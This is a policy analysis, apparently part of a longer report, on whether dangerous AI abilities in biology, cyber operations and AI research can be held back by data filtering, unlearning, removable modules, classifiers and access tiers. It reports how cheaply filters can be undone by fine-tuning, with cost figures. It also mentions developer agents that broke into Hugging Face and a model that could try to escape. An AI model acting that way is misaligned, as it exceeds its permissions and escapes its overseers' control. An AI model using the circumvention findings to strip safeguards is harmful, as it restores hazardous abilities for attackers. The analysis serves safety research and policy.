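A pacing scheme needs a model's ability in the restricted domain to grow more slowly as models improve, not just to be weak today. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, which suggests that this is possible. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures. Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and measured effects, where 1 is a perfect match.

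| | Gain from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on all proteins | Same gain, trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filtered models kept 36% of the normal improvement on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) and practically all of it elsewhere. The 36% is close to the input required for the shared-progress formula, which is the share of a domain's growth that comes from general improvement rather than the domain's own data. If the same share held for biology in the three-domain example, filtering would cut its growth from one doubling a year to 0.36 doublings, while cyber operations and office work continued at their current rates.

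Putting that number into a law would be rash. The study trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and most of the effect came from a single virus family, the retroviruses. Unlike a protein model, a general-purpose model can also read textbooks and reason about them, so its other abilities may make up for much more of the missing data.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. This suggests that a filter removes what a model remembers but leaves its ability to use what it finds, so an AI agent with access to a library might recover much of the missing knowledge. The team points out that a person with the same search tool could look up the facts without the model. That is true of single facts, but a capable agent could also combine hundreds of papers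 and apply them to a particular problem. General progress would improve that skill, and the filtering studies are too small to show how quickly this would reduce the filter's benefit.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on text they choose. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering had removed. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times as fast.

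Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable texts. The figure for their own largest protein model was $47 to $79. If the cost rose in proportion to size, undoing the filter on a model a thousand times larger would cost $47,000 to $79,000, which would stop a hobbyist but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

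Collecting the texts may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the fairly harmless dataset used in these tests, together with its accompanying questions, cost over $200,000 to make. Dangerous text would be harder to collect. This hardly applies to protein models, because most of the sequences are public.

The studies disagree about whether larger models are harder to retrain in a held-back domain. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting viral proteins. The largest models in both studies were far smaller than the ones that worry regulators.

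### Removing an ability after training

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before training a model, and to retrain it if that decision changes. Unlearning methods modify a finished model, so they require much less computation. A common one, RMU, adjusts the model so that its internal signals turn to noise when it processes text from the unwanted domain but stay the same for other text.

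Training a model to unlearn a domain leaves most of the knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford found that a 1.8-billion-parameter model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed one-thirteenth as much text to relearn medicine as a model trained without the medical tokens needed to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, and found that it soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could therefore restore a dangerous ability by accident.

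Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, in that it also kept the model from using biology texts included in its prompt. Combining the two protected better than either alone, but no combination stopped every attack the team tried.

Even a perfect unlearning method would do little to slow the growth of capability. The developer applies it after the model has gained the ability, and still has a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

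### Confining a domain to parameters that a developer can delete

Another approach lets the model learn everything but controls where it stores one subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud and colleagues, introduced the technique and tested it on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The team steered what the model learned from 20 words related to virology into a small part of the network, deleted that part, and then retrained the model on virology. Its prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on a set of hazardous biology texts and 0.032 higher on general text.

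Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They set aside a small portion of every layer for biology. Training then went as follows:

- On articles labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters changed.
- On a sample of articles known to be about something else, the reserved parameters were off, so the model learned to manage without them.
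- On everything else, training ran normally.

Afterwards the team set the reserved parameters to zero. The model needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

The method is attractive because it tolerates bad labels. Nobody can sort billions of documents perfectly, and when a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With reserved parameters, most of what the model learns from a missed document still goes into those parameters, because they already specialise in the subject. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model after leaving 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. The rest of the model had learned only as much Spanish as it would normally learn from about one million tokens.

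They also compared how much biology text each version of the Wikipedia model needed to catch up with an untreated one.

| Method | Biology text needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Deleting reserved parameters | 92 million |

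In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several domains at once, with separate modules for virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. A developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions of a model, whereas filtering needs a new run for each version. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as leaving out its data, and the effect grew with model size.

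How much removing a domain weakens a model in that domain varies widely. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data, the model with the relevant modules removed was as good in those domains as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, a setback of less than one doubling of computing power. Filtering the data with the same labels set the model back even less, to the level of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Rathi and Radford reported a setback of nearly 13 doublings in medicine, but they measured it differently and used much more careful labels. Good labels may matter as much as the choice of method.

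The relearning test in Roland and colleagues was also mild. It used about half a million tokens regardless of model size, so part of the apparent increase in resistance comes from giving larger models fewer tokens relative to their size.

A developer that uses removable modules still has the complete model. The method therefore slows the spread of an ability but not its development, unless the developer permanently deletes the module. It still has a large advantage over the safeguards companies use today, because the public's copy would lack the ability itself.

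### Screening requests and vetting users

Today's leading models have the dangerous skills, and their developers use two tools to restrict access to those skills. The first is a classifier, a separate program that reads each request, and often the model's answer, and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. If that estimate is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the answer or passes the request to a weaker model. The second is an access tier, which gives vetted users a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

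Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model sold with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model the company had held back in August 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, but vetted users can get more help with them.

Nearly all requests are harmless, so even an accurate classifier blocks more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 990 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, and let ten dangerous ones through. A stricter setting would catch some of those ten but block more legitimate questions from people such as biologists and network engineers. Vetting users helps because the developer can loosen the classifier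 for people whose work explains their questions.

These safeguards can fail. Rathi and Radford describe a cat-and-mouse game in which people keep finding ways around them, and O'Brien and colleagues think classifiers can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks but are unlikely to prevent them all. Even safeguards that never failed would not fully solve the pacing problem, because the ability would remain in the model's weights.

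A thief who copied the weights would get the model without the screening classifiers. If the developer published the weights, any user could remove them, as Maiwald and colleagues note. Open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months, according to O'Brien and colleagues. Access tiers can therefore keep a dangerous ability from spreading for only about that long, unless developers of open models leave the ability out.

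The screens also apply only to customers' use of the model, so they don't cover a developer's own agents, like those that broke into Hugging Face. In a podcast on ways to slow AI down, 80,000 Hours similarly points out that safety checkpoints usually apply once a model is already close to dangerous. By then somebody could steal it, or it could try to escape.

### Narrow specialist systems

If it is hard to remove one ability from a general-purpose model, developers could instead build specialised models that never had it. A protein model can help design a drug, but it can't break into a computer or improve its own training code. Biology could then advance without increasing cyber ability, which is what separate limits are meant to achieve. Maiwald and colleagues credit specialised models with rapid advances in biotechnology, so this is already happening to some extent.

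A narrow system can still be dangerous in its own field. Protein models, for example, could help someone design a hazardous virus. Their developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for many people to modify. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, therefore left many viruses out of the training data.

That kind of filter had uneven results in tests by Maiwald and colleagues. For the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects fell by an average of 0.124 across viral proteins, but by 0.342 for retroviruses and only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The filtered model also regained some of the lost ability from permitted data, making up 63% of its original shortfall on viral proteins after training on laboratory results for non-viral ones.

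One finding favours controlling the data itself. When the team left only some families of virus out of the training data, the model's ability to predict proteins from the other families hardly changed. Predicting a family's proteins seems to depend mostly on data from that family, so access controls on newly collected data about a few dangerous viruses could limit what models can do with those viruses without holding back the rest of virology. These controls would do little about data that is already public.

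Narrow systems are a less convincing substitute outside the sciences. Much office work consists of reading documents, talking to people and moving between programs, and a system that can do all that is a general-purpose model. Specialist tools also don't stay separate from general models, since coding agents can now operate biological tools. In cyber security, a specialist tool would itself be the problem, because a system built to find and repair software flaws has the skills an attacker wants.

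### Biological and chemical weapons

Biology looks like the easiest hazardous domain to separate from the others. Part of the danger comes from specific facts in fairly few documents, and the stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested removed less than a tenth of their training text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge like this but fails for general tendencies, such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training text.

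The evidence is also better for biology and medicine than for other domains. Several teams have used different methods to hold models back in one of these two fields, and all found that performance fell clearly in the target domain and only a little outside it. But they measured prediction error or performance on exam questions, and they tested models much smaller than the ones companies sell.

A filter aimed at weapons would also miss part of the danger. The laboratory trial tested novices on growing cells and assembling DNA, everyday techniques that students learn. A model that gave good advice on them would help an attacker even if it had no weapons knowledge. To remove that help, a developer would have to take out much of ordinary laboratory biology, making the model far less useful to medicine. So a developer can probably separate weapons knowledge from the rest of biology, but not practical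 laboratory advice.

Chemistry may work the same way, since it too has a specialised literature. The filtering studies hardly tested it, apart from Anthropic's experiment, which covered several kinds of weapon together.

### Cyber operations

Finding flaws in software takes the same understanding of programs as fixing them. Removing that understanding from a model would make it worse at writing software and unable to repair other people's, and programming is one of the main things customers pay for. If cyber ability is a by-product of better prediction, as Pachocki's essay for OpenAI argues, there may also be no particular set of documents to leave out of the training data.

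The one removal experiment that mentions cyber security doesn't settle the question. Roland and colleagues trained their module on academic papers about the subject and measured how well the model could predict more of them. A model can get worse at predicting such papers and still find bugs. Their Lisp module shows that a developer can remove much of what a model knows about one programming language and keep the others, but this would hardly hinder an attacker, because similar mistakes occur in many languages. The team warns that clean separation may be impossible with any method when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

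The later stages of an attack may be easier to separate. Turning a flaw into a working break-in and moving through a network unnoticed are more specialised than finding the flaw, and according to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview advanced mostly in exploiting flaws. A developer could leave such tasks out of reinforcement learning, but it is unclear how much that would achieve.

In cyber operations, the ability to find flaws appears hard to separate from general software ability, and whether the ability to exploit them can be separated is not yet known. The evidence is weak in both cases, consisting largely of developers' own accounts and the overlap with programming. This complicates setting a separate limit for cyber operations, the domain where the case for a limit is strongest today. Access tiers can still give defenders a head start. But if the overlap is as large as it looks, slowing the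 growth of attack skills to a rate that defenders can absorb would also slow general software ability.

### Automated AI research

An AI system that does AI research writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next. An engineering assistant without the first three skills would be of little use. A filter could remove machine learning papers from the training data, but a model that can read would regain much of that knowledge from the documents given to it by the company using it.

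In AI research, the company that would have to hold back a model's ability is also the one that most wants to use it. Filters and classifiers are meant to hinder outsiders who have little data, little money or no access to the model's weights. An AI developer has the data, money and access to retrain a filtered model, and could do so for a tiny fraction of what it spends on research. It also has a strong incentive to do this. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

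AI research skill is judged the hardest of the hazardous abilities to separate from a model's other abilities, but none of the filtering or unlearning experiments tried to remove it. The argument for that judgement is still fairly strong, because AI research clearly overlaps with ordinary engineering and the usual safeguards are aimed at the wrong people. A limit on AI research would have to be a rule about use, like Anthropic's 14-day wait, which outside evaluators could check without knowing whether the skill is separable.
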